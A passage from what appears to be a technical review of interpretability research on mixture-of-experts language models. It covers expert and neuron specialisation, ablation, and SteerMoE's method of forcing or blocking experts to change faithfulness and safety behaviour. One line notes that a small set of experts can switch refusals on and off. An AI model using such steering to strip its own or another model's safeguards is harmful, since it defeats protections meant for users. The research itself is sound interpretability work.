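| Dense 1.3B | 6% of neurons on average | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE 6.9B | The experts most active on the subject | −4.9 | −2.2 |

Monet's removals are clearly the most selective. Park and colleagues did not compare them with removing the same number of randomly chosen experts, but accuracy on the other subjects serves as a partial control. Removing the history experts, the largest group at about 7.5% of the total, lowered accuracy on the other subjects by only 0.2 points.

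The researchers also suppressed sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2, which lowered scores in nearly every subject. Most of the drop came from running the model through the autoencoders, which took off about four points before the researchers suppressed any features.

The losses on the target subjects are harder to interpret. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Removing the matching experts lowered Monet's score from 29.6% to 24.1% on chemistry and from 25.3% to 22.2% on mathematics, but it had shown little ability in either subject to begin with. The 4.1-point drop in engineering is only six questions out of 145. Biology is a better test because Monet started at 40.5%. Removing the biology experts lowered this to 35.8%, so although the removal is selective, it left about 70% of Monet's margin over guessing.

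### Switching off programming languages and toxicity

The results for programming languages are much stronger. Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet on code and removed the experts for one language at a time. The table gives the percentage of programming problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passes the tests.

| Language removed | Before | After | Average change in the other five |
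|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 31.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| C++ | 27.4 | 12.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | 28.7 | 8.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 30.4 | 21.3 | −1.4 |
| Lua | 17.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| PHP | 28.2 | 1.6 | −1.1 |

The model's ability in Python, Lua and PHP almost disappears when their experts are removed, while the other languages barely change. JavaScript lost the least, even though it had the most experts, about 11% of the total. In the printed examples, the model without its Python experts continued one Python function with a shell script and another with C-like code. It may have lost the tendency to write Python rather than the ability to solve the problem. Programming languages also look very different from each other, which makes them easier for a router to separate than biology and chemistry.

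To reduce toxicity, Park and colleagues removed the experts whose routing scores correlated most with the toxicity of the text. They gave the model prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and generated 25 continuations of each. Before the removal, at least one continuation was toxic for 92.6% of the prompts. Removing 4.1% of the experts lowered this to 76.8% without changing the average benchmark score. Removing 14.4% lowered it to 56.4% but also lowered the benchmark average from 47.8% to 46.7%.

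Correlation with toxicity is a crude way to choose which experts to delete. Park and colleagues show four toxic experts. One responds to "damn", often in friendly sentences, and another to words for diseases, mostly in text about preventing them. Deleting the disease expert might make the model worse at health topics, and the damage could easily go unnoticed in a general benchmark average.

Deleting an expert in Monet also leaves the weights unchanged. Removing expert (i, j) means using a mask to set the product aᵢbⱼ to zero. The halves Uᵢ and Vⱼ have to stay, because each also belongs to 511 other experts. Someone who has the weights could therefore restore the expert by removing the mask. Once arbitrary pairs are missing, the sum no longer factorises, so the computation is slower and uses more memory.

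### MoE-X and the wide sparse layer

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, use the neuron as the unit and give the model many more of them. They first trained small models on records of chess games, where the properties of the board give a known list of concepts to look for. For each property, they found the neuron that detects it best, measured by F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms). Coverage is the average of these best scores over all properties. Widening the feed-forward layer raised coverage, and so did making its activations sparser, though the sparsest setting wasn't always the best. A layer 16 times as wide as the residual stream reached a coverage of 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a layer of the usual fourfold width plus a sparse autoencoder, at a similar total size.

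A very wide layer is expensive to run, but a mixture-of-experts layer is already a wide layer of which only part runs. Suppose neuron i of expert e has the key k(e, i) and the value v(e, i), and the router gives the expert the weight gₑ. The layer's output is

y = Σₑ gₑ Σᵢ σ(k(e, i) · x) v(e, i) = Σₑ Σᵢ [gₑ σ(k(e, i) · x)] v(e, i)

The right-hand side is one large feed-forward layer, and the bracketed term is each neuron's activation. Neurons in unselected experts have an activation of zero. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each and two experts active, the layer has 16,384 neurons, of which at most 4,096 have nonzero activations.

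Those 4,096 can still all fire at once, so Yang and colleagues made two changes, and call the result MoE-X. The first is to use ReLU in the experts, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to about 166. The second is a router that prefers the experts in which the fewest neurons will fire. Counting them exactly would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number from the experts' weights. It treats the readings k(e, i) · x within an expert as if they followed a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, both of which it can calculate cheaply for each input. With D neurons in the expert,

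expected number of active neurons = D Φ(μ / s)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If μ is −1 and s is 1, for example, about 16% of the neurons should fire, or 325 out of 2,048. If μ is −2, the estimate drops to 47, and the router would prefer that expert. Training also adjusts the weights through this formula, which pushes the experts the model favours toward sparser activity.

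The next table compares chess models that use the same number of parameters to process each character of a move. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the whole board.

| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, second version | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
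| Switch Transformer | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X scores highest without increasing prediction loss, but an ordinary Switch Transformer has almost the same coverage. This fits what Herbst and colleagues found, that single neurons inside the experts of ordinary mixture-of-experts models often predict a concept well. Most of MoE-X's advantage in reconstruction comes from ReLU, which raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829. The new router added only 0.011. The comparison also somewhat favours MoE-X, because Yang and colleagues started its training from a dense model's weights.

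Monet does worse than the ordinary dense model on both measures of interpretability. Yang and colleagues suspect that sharing halves keeps Monet's experts from working independently. However, they scored neurons, while Park and colleagues base their claims on the routing scores of whole experts, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

On a dataset of web text, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for a dense GPT-2. But MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token and GPT-2 used 124 million, so this isn't a matched comparison. A Switch Transformer of the same size as MoE-X did better, at 18.4, but among the larger models MoE-X did slightly better than Switch, 14.8 to 15.4. In an automated test of neuron descriptions, the smaller MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the larger one did better.

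### Linear experts at equal compute

The experts in Schug's models are the simplest of all, with no nonlinearity of their own. As in Monet, the router uses two short lists of scores, here one for the rows of a grid of experts and one for the columns. Each expert's score is the sum of its row and column scores, so 2,000 row and column scores are enough for a million experts. Each expert still has its own read and write vectors, so deleting an expert removes its weights.

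Schug compares accuracy more carefully than the other work discussed here. For each of four computing budgets, Schug trained models of many sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, and adjusted the amount of text so that every run within a budget used the same number of arithmetic operations. The models with small experts were more accurate than dense models at all four budgets. But they can take longer to run than dense models that use the same number of operations, because current chips are much better at processing dense blocks of numbers than at fetching scattered experts.

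Removing the nonlinearity also makes the model easier to analyse. Once the selected experts, attention patterns and normalisation factors are fixed for a given text, the rest of the network is linear up to the final softmax. One can therefore split a token's score exactly into the contributions of individual experts, although this doesn't explain why the router selected them. There is no measure of how readable the individual experts are, since Schug's analysis of the small story model covered sets of experts and not what each expert does.

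### Parity bottlenecks

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, keep the feed-forward layer dense and restrict its input. A bottleneck before the layer replaces the input with a weighted sum of a few directions from a very long list, and each of these directions is a unit.

Storing and learning such a list in every layer would take too much memory, so the model calculates each direction from its number in the list. The entries of a direction differ only in sign, and their shared magnitude is set so that the direction has length 1. Each entry's sign depends on a fixed subset of the binary digits of the direction's number. The entry is positive if that subset contains an even number of ones and negative if it contains an odd number. Direction 5, for example, is 101 in binary. An entry that uses the first and last digits is positive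 because both are ones, while an entry that uses only the first digit is negative. With well-chosen subsets, any two directions are almost at right angles. In a model of width 2,048, the absolute value of their cosine similarity is never more than about 0.04.

The directions start with no meaning. Training is meant to assign a concept to each one, since the feed-forward layer can use only the active directions. To avoid scoring every direction, the model scores a first group and then only the "children" of the highest-scoring directions in that group.

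Mack and colleagues estimate that training a model with this design takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense model. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss that a dense model reached after 3 billion, and each token took 1.2 times as long.

They compared the directions with sparse autoencoders trained on dense models of similar loss. On three standard tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun for a name, changing the model's answer took fewer edits with the parity features. These features also detected concepts better and showed almost no feature absorption. But they were harder to describe, and did worse than both kinds of autoencoder in an automated test of their descriptions. The dense layer behind the bottleneck still has no description.

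### Single weights in weight-sparse transformers

The smallest unit is a single weight. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether the nonzero weights in the feed-forward layers have roles that people can understand. They used two models, one trained on Python code with about 99% of its weights at zero, and one trained on simple stories with about 98% at zero.

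For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules, each a short program that decides whether the weight matters at a given position. A good rule has to pass two checks. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies should undo most of the damage, and restoring it only everywhere else should undo very little:

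score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Recovery is the share of the damage undone by restoring a removed weight where the rule applies, and inverse is the share undone by restoring it elsewhere. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces the rise to 0.002, the recovery is 0.8. If restoring it elsewhere leaves a rise of 0.009, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75 and the rule applies to at most half of all positions.

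| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, 12% of the weights in Pythia seemed to have a readable role, but almost none of those roles held up on new text. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect passed the stricter test. One of these weights mattered mostly around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

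Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in every model did not pass. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested only when a weight matters, not what it contributes in those cases. Mack and colleagues cite an estimate that weight-sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training a dense model.

### Cost against evidence

The five designs use different tests of interpretability, so their scores can't rank them.

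| Design | Unit | Interpretability result | Cost compared with a dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | A pair of half-experts | No overall score for experts; neurons score below a dense model in chess | 0.6 to 1.7 benchmark points on equal data |
| MoE-X | A neuron inside an expert | Chess coverage of 0.428, against 0.356 | No rise in chess loss at equal active size |
| Linear experts (Schug) | One read and one write vector | None for single experts | None at equal compute |
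| Parity bottleneck | A direction in the layer's input | Mixed against sparse autoencoders | 8 to 14 times the training cost |
| Weight-sparse | A single weight | 10% to 15% pass, against 1.5% or less | 100 to 1,000 times the training cost |

The more efficient designs have the weakest evidence that their units are readable, while the least efficient design has been tested most strictly. This may partly reflect their builders' aims, since Schug was also trying to make models more efficient. A design that already predicts text well at equal compute has the best chance of wide use, so the missing test of its experts is an important gap.

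All of these models are small by current standards, with at most about 4 billion parameters, and each had to be trained for the purpose. Identifying the units in one model also doesn't explain how other models work. For example, finding experts for Python in Monet doesn't show where a model already in use stores its knowledge of Python, or whether that knowledge is in separable units at all. MoE-X starts from dense weights, which suggests that developers could convert an existing model instead of training one from scratch, but the further training may change what the model's neurons do.

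## What the experts of ordinary mixture-of-experts models do

Many large language models already contain separate experts. If people could describe what those experts do, there would be less need to split layers after training or to design special models. The tests on Switch Transformer were mildly encouraging, although barring the model from using a task's experts barely lowered its accuracy. Researchers have since studied larger models and reached quite different conclusions:

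- Experts specialise in subjects. The developers of OLMoE and of several DeepSeek models report that text from different fields uses different experts.
- Experts respond to particular tokens or to syntax. The developers of Mixtral saw no obvious link between experts and topics, and those of OpenMoE, an early open model, found that routing depends on the token and hardly on its context.
- Each expert performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Herbst and colleagues take this view.
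- A small core of experts does most of the work on every subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, call this core a standing committee.
- Each expert handles many unrelated things, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp*.

### Probing the neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues began with the neurons inside the experts. They used k-sparse probing, which measures how well k neurons can detect a concept. For each neuron j, the method computes

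aⱼ = |average activation on tokens with the concept − average activation on tokens without it|

The method keeps the k neurons with the largest aⱼ and trains a simple classifier on their activations alone. If a classifier using one neuron does as well as one using 64, that neuron tracks the concept closely. The concept is spread over many neurons if the score keeps rising with k.

Herbst and colleagues tested 12 models on 58 concepts related to parts of speech, LaTeX, code and ordinary text, using 5,000 tokens per concept. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often did nearly as well as 64, but in dense models it did much worse. Scores were also higher in models that run a smaller share of their experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, than in Mixtral. To check whether size explained the difference, they compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family. Both have about 7 billion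 parameters, but OLMoE uses only about 1 billion of them on each token. OLMoE's neurons still did clearly better.

However, the design favours mixture-of-experts models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues report the best result from any layer and, in these models, from any expert. A dense model has one candidate per layer, while OLMoE has 64 per layer and 1,024 in total. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 candidates, so this bias may also explain part of the link between sparse routing and high scores.

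The probes also used only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert, so the router may already have done much of the sorting. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert contain the concept, a classifier that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95 without using any neuron. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, and they chose this design to measure what the expert itself represents. The result suggests that one neuron is often enough to detect a concept once the router has narrowed down the input, but it doesn't show that the neuron has only one meaning.

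### Describing whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then treated each expert as a single unit and used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to describe it. They measured an expert's activity by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, because the router can pick an expert that contributes almost nothing. For every expert in 14 layers of three models, they gave Gemini the 20 passages with the highest peaks of activity and the three tokens that the expert's output promoted most at each peak. Gemini wrote one sentence about the expert's role. To score that sentence, they had Gemini judge whether it fitted each of 20 passages, ten on which the expert was active and ten on which other experts were. Most experts had an F1 score above 0.8.

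Many of the descriptions are very narrow. One OLMoE expert is active on "amine" in "glutamine" and promotes word endings that continue rare chemical names. Another promotes closing brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. A few experts are closer to subject specialists, such as one active mostly on patents and legal documents.

A score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "active" would score 0.67 with ten passages of each kind. Lasy and colleagues also point out that the ten positive passages came from those on which the expert was most active. In their own test, a passage counted as positive if the router had sent any of its tokens to the expert. Only 15% of the passages were positive, close to how often an average expert runs. A description also had to fit the context as well as the token. The table shows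 the average F1 scores on OLMoE and on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model.

| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Descriptions by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Descriptions by RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On OLMoE, the one-sentence descriptions did worse than a plain list of tokens, and 19% of them scored zero because they were too narrow. The descriptions seem to capture what an expert does when it contributes most strongly but miss much of what it does otherwise.

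Lasy and colleagues developed RouterInterp on the assumption that an expert has many roles. The method finds the 45 sparse autoencoder features that most affect whether the router picks the expert. For each feature, a language model compares passages that went to the expert with passages that did not. It then combines the results for all the features into one description. These descriptions score higher, but they are longer and list many separate cases.

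To test whether those cases belong together, Lasy and colleagues took each expert's 20 most predictive features and sorted their descriptions into about 50 topics. If an expert covered a single subject, its features would all fall into one topic, while 20 features drawn at random would cover about 16.6. Experts averaged 11.3 topics in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. An expert's features are therefore somewhat related, but closer to a random collection than to a single subject. For example, one expert handled both instructions for the C compiler and the names of spices and herbs.

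Lasy and colleagues explain this by extending the idea of superposition from neurons to experts. Compiler instructions and spices rarely appear in the same passage, so one expert can store computations for both with little interference. Computations for two closely related topics would interfere more often.

### Tracing an expert's effect on the next word

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether experts affect the model's answer as their descriptions suggest, using 30 randomly chosen OLMoE experts, ten from each of three layers. Gemini used each expert's description to write 20 sentences, each with a trigger word, on which the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much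 their outputs directly raised the target's score.

In most cases, the expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. On control sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time.

Both numbers should be compared with a baseline. OLMoE runs eight of its 64 experts on each token, and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all must be in the top eight. The average expert is inactive on 87.5% of tokens. If the control test looked only at the trigger word, as the set-up implies, a rate of 80% is no better than expected from an expert chosen at random. The contrast between the two sets of sentences is the useful evidence, because it shows that the descriptions can predict where an expert will run.

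The test measures attribution, although Herbst and colleagues call it causal. It calculates how much an expert's output directly changes the target's score, without removing the expert. Later layers might cancel that contribution, and other experts might compensate if the expert were removed. The test also doesn't show what else the expert does.

### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues studied how routing is distributed across subjects. They sorted the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam into nine fields and calculated each expert's average routing weight in each field. An expert was a candidate for the committee if it ranked among the most heavily weighted in more than 80% of the fields. From these candidates, they kept the ones with the best combinations of high average rank and stable rank. The table covers an early, a middle and a late layer of each model.

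| Model | Experts per layer | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 3–4 | 61–71% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 3–5 | 51–67% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 2–3 | 30–44% |

The top experts hardly changed from field to field. The average overlap between two fields, measured as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either, was about 0.87 in all three models. For comparison, two sets of eight experts that have seven in common overlap by 0.78. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has a committee of experts used across fields even though it also has two shared experts that always run, which its developers added so that the other experts could specialise.

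However, Wang, Xu and colleagues normally recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same way whatever the subject, and the model is about to do the same thing, which is to name an option. The same experts could easily dominate at that point and still play a small part elsewhere. This would also explain how the routing can be so uneven in models whose training rewards an even spread of work over all tokens. (The researchers do cite supplementary results on general web text, where the endings vary.)

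The committee's membership also depends on how many experts are active. Reducing the number of active experts in OLMoE from eight to six left only 39% of the original members on the committee, and reducing it to four left 17%.

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested whether the committee matters by suppressing its members in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% when they did this in an early layer, 9% in a middle one and 3% in a late one. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to at least 36%, so much of the damage was to the model's ability to produce an answer. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with suppressing random experts or others that run equally often. Disabling the most heavily used experts would presumably do a lot of damage whether or not they formed a committee.

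*What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that general experts dominate, in three models and on three kinds of task. But the few experts that favoured a task still mattered. In an emotion-classification task, reducing these experts' routing scores lowered Mixtral's accuracy from 51.4% to 43.1% and a DeepSeek model's from 60.8% to 55.6%. An expert's share of the routing is therefore a poor guide to its importance for a particular task.

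### What the router responds to

Experts may be hard to describe because of how the router works. It scores experts by multiplying a token's vector h by a matrix P, so the scores of two tokens differ by P(h₁ − h₂), which is small whenever the vectors are similar. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, confirmed in five models that similar vectors lead to similar experts. Dissimilar vectors can also lead to similar experts, because multiplying by P can shrink the difference between them to almost nothing. They conclude that explaining what experts do is at least as hard as explaining the model's internal vectors.

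A token's vector reflects its context more and more as it passes through the layers. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to much the same experts in everyday text and in text about code, but the overlap shrank in later layers. This contradicts OpenMoE's finding that context hardly affects routing, which Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute to insufficient training.

The vectors reflect more than subject matter. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 different models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about as many as one model's solutions to two different problems. The way a solution was written seems to have affected the routing as much as the problem itself.

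Their results are another reason to doubt measurements of a committee taken at the end of a prompt. While reading its input, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts in its late layers for a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon. The patterns diverged once the model began to answer the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but did much more harm when the text included an answer. The researchers suspect that late layers represent the start of the coming answer, which is similar for many prompts because the model always opens with a fixed format.

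Some of the disagreement may come from real differences between models. Mixtral's developers probably started from a trained dense model, which would leave its experts more alike. The penalty for uneven use of experts can also discourage them from specializing by subject. If it applies to small batches of text that cover few subjects, the router can avoid it only by spreading each subject over many experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite earlier work in which models trained this way used the same experts for every topic.

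### Specialised neurons across experts

If an expert mixes several roles, its neurons may still be specialised. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, therefore ranked all the neurons in a layer together, regardless of which expert they belong to. The score of neuron i in expert e is

score(e, i) = ‖v(e, i)‖ √( Σₜ [gₑ(t) a(e, i, t)]² )

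where gₑ(t) is the router's weight for the expert on token t, a(e, i, t) is the neuron's activation and v(e, i) is the vector it writes. A neuron scores highly if it writes a lot to the residual stream over the whole text.

They applied this to six models and nine kinds of text, including code, medical exam questions and Chinese prose. For each kind, they took the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Two separate samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model. Samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% for random sets of neurons.

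The router could produce some of this difference, because a neuron can score only on tokens that reach its expert. If routing were the only cause, the neurons within an expert would rank in the same order for every kind of text. Given how many top neurons each expert had, different kinds of text would share 29% to 49% of their top neurons. They shared far fewer, so the same expert uses partly different neurons for different kinds of text.

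Vocabulary also explains only part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 distinct tokens that appeared in every sample. Different kinds of text then shared more neurons, up to 48% in OLMoE, but the gap between texts of the same kind and texts of different kinds was still 74% to 91% of its original size. The models use different neurons for the same common word in a medical question and in a piece of code.

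Zhou and colleagues found that specialised neurons, those that ranked highly for just one kind of text, were unevenly spread over the experts. For each kind, 13% to 23% of experts had more than their share of these neurons and together held 66% to 83% of them. The router also tended to favour these experts on new text of the matching kind. But most experts with many neurons for one kind of text also contained neurons for others, so an expert can receive a lot of medical text without specialising only in medicine.

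Neurons' importance also keeps changing after experts' importance has largely settled. Between consecutive saved copies of OLMoE during its initial training, the median rank correlation was 0.99 for experts and 0.94 for neurons. As with T5's groups, part of this gap may come from adding up many neurons in each expert, but Zhou and colleagues found that neurons changed rank within experts even when the routing barely changed.

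They also tested whether the models depend on these neurons. Removing the top 10% of neurons for code reduced scores on two programming tests to at most 0.4% in all six models, including one that had scored 98% on one of the tests. Removing the top 10% for mathematics reduced accuracy on grade-school problems to about 1% or less. Removing a random 10% never lowered the score on any task by more than 16 points.

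These neurons are clearly necessary, but the test doesn't show that they are specialised. Each removed set included neurons that were also important for other kinds of text, and Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks that matched the removed set. A model without its top code neurons might also fail at medicine and Chinese, and the comparison with random neurons can't rule this out.

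### Where the findings conflict

Part of the dispute arises because researchers use "specialisation" for different measurements. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) lists measures that range from comparing token distributions across domains to removing the most-used experts, and notes that the more precise recent ones are hard to interpret.

A single model can have both a standing committee of experts and experts with subject preferences. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top experts at the last token of an exam question are nearly the same for every field. But over all the tokens of a text, the experts with extra neurons for one kind of text received 40% of the routing on that kind and 14% on the others. Zhou and colleagues also compared broader categories, such as code and Chinese, which are easier to tell apart than history and law.

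The disagreement between Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues is more direct, because both describe when whole experts are active and both studied OLMoE. One-sentence descriptions work for an expert's strongest contributions but fail for much of its ordinary use. However, counting topics could make an expert look more mixed than it is. For example, an expert that closes brackets would respond to mathematics, code and citations, but its task would be the same in each. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs by the computation they need, though compiler instructions and spices have no obvious task in common.

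Herbst and colleagues offer weak evidence that experts specialize in tasks rather than topics. They sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared the tokens that each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In the late layers, the experts differed from that average much more with 5,000 narrow clusters than with 10 broad ones. The evidence is weak because finer categories tend to show larger differences whatever the experts do.

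Studies that change the experts themselves also don't settle whether each expert has a single role. Developers can remove half of a model's experts and keep most of its coding ability, and SteerMoE can turn refusals on and off through a small set of experts. Lasy and colleagues point out that such results show an expert takes part in a behaviour, not that it does nothing else. Monet reports that removing the OLMoE experts most active on one subject also lowered accuracy on the other subjects, which suggests that many of those experts contribute to more than one subject.

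## Switching units on and off while the model runs

Most descriptions of neurons, experts and features come from observing when they are active. Switching a unit off, or changing its strength, tests whether the unit affects the model's behaviour as its description suggests. This can also be useful in practice, because it changes behaviour without retraining and is easy to undo.

### The operations and their assumptions

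Let y be the output of a feed-forward layer on an input x, and let u(x) be the part of y that one unit contributes. The table lists four ways to change u(x). Here ū is the unit's average contribution over a large body of text, ε is random noise in the directions the unit writes to, and s is the unit's new strength as a multiple of its old strength.

| Operation | New output of the layer | What it assumes |
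|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | y − u(x) | Later layers can handle the unit's complete absence |
| Mean ablation | y − u(x) + ū | The average is a normal value for later layers |
| Noise ablation | y + ε | The noise hides the unit's information and does no other harm |
| Scaling | y + (s − 1) u(x) | Later layers respond sensibly to unusual strengths |

The formulas are exact for the layer itself, so the assumptions all concern the rest of the network. Suppose a unit adds between 4 and 6 to some coordinate on every token. Zero ablation removes both the variation, which may carry information, and a steady 5 that later layers were trained with. Mean ablation keeps the 5. But if a unit adds 0 on half of all tokens and 10 on the other half, its average of 5 is a value later layers never normally receive. Scaling can go much further outside the usual range. For example, the Mixture of Decoders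 steering test added 100 times an expert's output.

In a mixture-of-experts model, one can also change which experts run. Blocking an expert lowers its router score so that the router never picks it, and forcing an expert raises its score so that the router always does. The router still picks K experts, and many models then rescale their weights to add up to one:

y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x) / Σ pᵢ, with both sums over the K selected experts

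where pᵢ is the router's probability for expert i. Suppose four experts have the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and K is 2. The layer normally computes 0.57 E₁(x) + 0.43 E₂(x). Zero ablation of expert 1 leaves 0.43 E₂(x). Blocking expert 1 gives 0.6 E₂(x) + 0.4 E₃(x), so it also brings in expert 3 and gives expert 2 more weight. Any change in behaviour could come from the loss of expert 1 or from its replacement.

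Blocking and forcing both rely on experts behaving sensibly on tokens the router would not have sent to them. But *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out that the ordinary training loss evaluates only the experts that run on a token, so it doesn't measure how well the others would have done.

### How SteerMoE chooses and switches experts

The best-known method of this kind is SteerMoE, which Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*. It starts with pairs of texts that show opposite behaviours. To make models more faithful to documents, the researchers gave the model questions about Wikipedia passages, each once after the passage and once alone. Without the passage, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. For safety, both texts in a pair contained the same request, but one had a safe reply and the other an unsafe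 one.

The method then counts how often the router picks each expert on the tokens that matter, which are the question in the first case and the reply in the second. The score of an expert is its risk difference:

Δ = A₁/N₁ − A₂/N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of tokens counted in the two sets of texts, and A₁ and A₂ are the numbers on which the expert ran. An expert that runs on 30% of question tokens when the passage is present and on 10% when it is absent has a score of 0.2.

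A ratio would favour rare experts, because an expert that ran 50 times in one set and once in the other would rank very highly. Fayyaz and colleagues tested both kinds of score by blocking the 1,000 top-ranked experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Accuracy on MQuAKE, one of their faithfulness tests, rose from 81% to 97% when they ranked experts by risk difference and fell to 78% when they used a score based on ratios.

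Next, the method forces the experts with the most positive scores and blocks those with the most negative ones. To force an expert, it sets the logarithm of the expert's probability slightly above the highest one for that token. To block it, it sets the logarithm slightly below the lowest:

force: log p ← max(log p) + 0.01

block: log p ← min(log p) − 0.01

In the example above, forcing expert 4 would give about 0.5 E₄(x) + 0.5 E₁(x). The small margin keeps the forced expert from taking nearly all the weight. The same experts stay forced or blocked on every token.

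Fayyaz and colleagues recommend choosing how many experts to block or force by trying several values and checking both the target behaviour and the fluency of the text. For faithfulness, they blocked 500 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3. In Mixtral, they blocked 100 of the 256 and forced another ten. For safety, they blocked none and forced between 5 and 20.

### What SteerMoE achieved

The faithfulness tests covered six models. In three benchmarks, the document contains a false statement, and the model should answer according to the document. In "Unanswerable", the sentence with the answer is missing, and in "Inconsistent", several documents contradict each other. In both cases, the model should point out the problem. MCTest is a control that measures ordinary question answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

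| Model | Inconsistent | Unanswerable | Counterfactual | CF-TriviaQA | MQuAKE | MCTest (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28 → 45 | 47 → 59 | 52 → 57 | 81 → 85 | 81 → 97 | 95 → 95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74 → 88 | 37 → 43 | 35 → 42 | 52 → 64 | 83 → 97 | 95 → 98 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78 → 80 | 28 → 24 | 42 → 51 | 64 → 72 | 75 → 91 | 96 → 92 |
| OLMoE | 40 → 45 | 26 → 38 | 68 → 70 | 82 → 82 | 97 → 94 | 84 → 83 |
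| Phi-3.5-MoE | 21 → 19 | 29 → 39 | 56 → 64 | 78 → 82 | 39 → 60 | 98 → 95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52 → 55 | 49 → 28 | 64 → 68 | 71 → 79 | 47 → 74 | 95 → 88 |

The headline gain of 27 points is Mixtral's result on MQuAKE. Of the 30 faithfulness results, 25 improved, and the average gain across all 30 was about 7 points. Mixtral also had the largest losses, 21 points on unanswerable questions and 7 on the control. The experts that help a model rely on a document may also make it more likely to answer when the document doesn't contain the answer.

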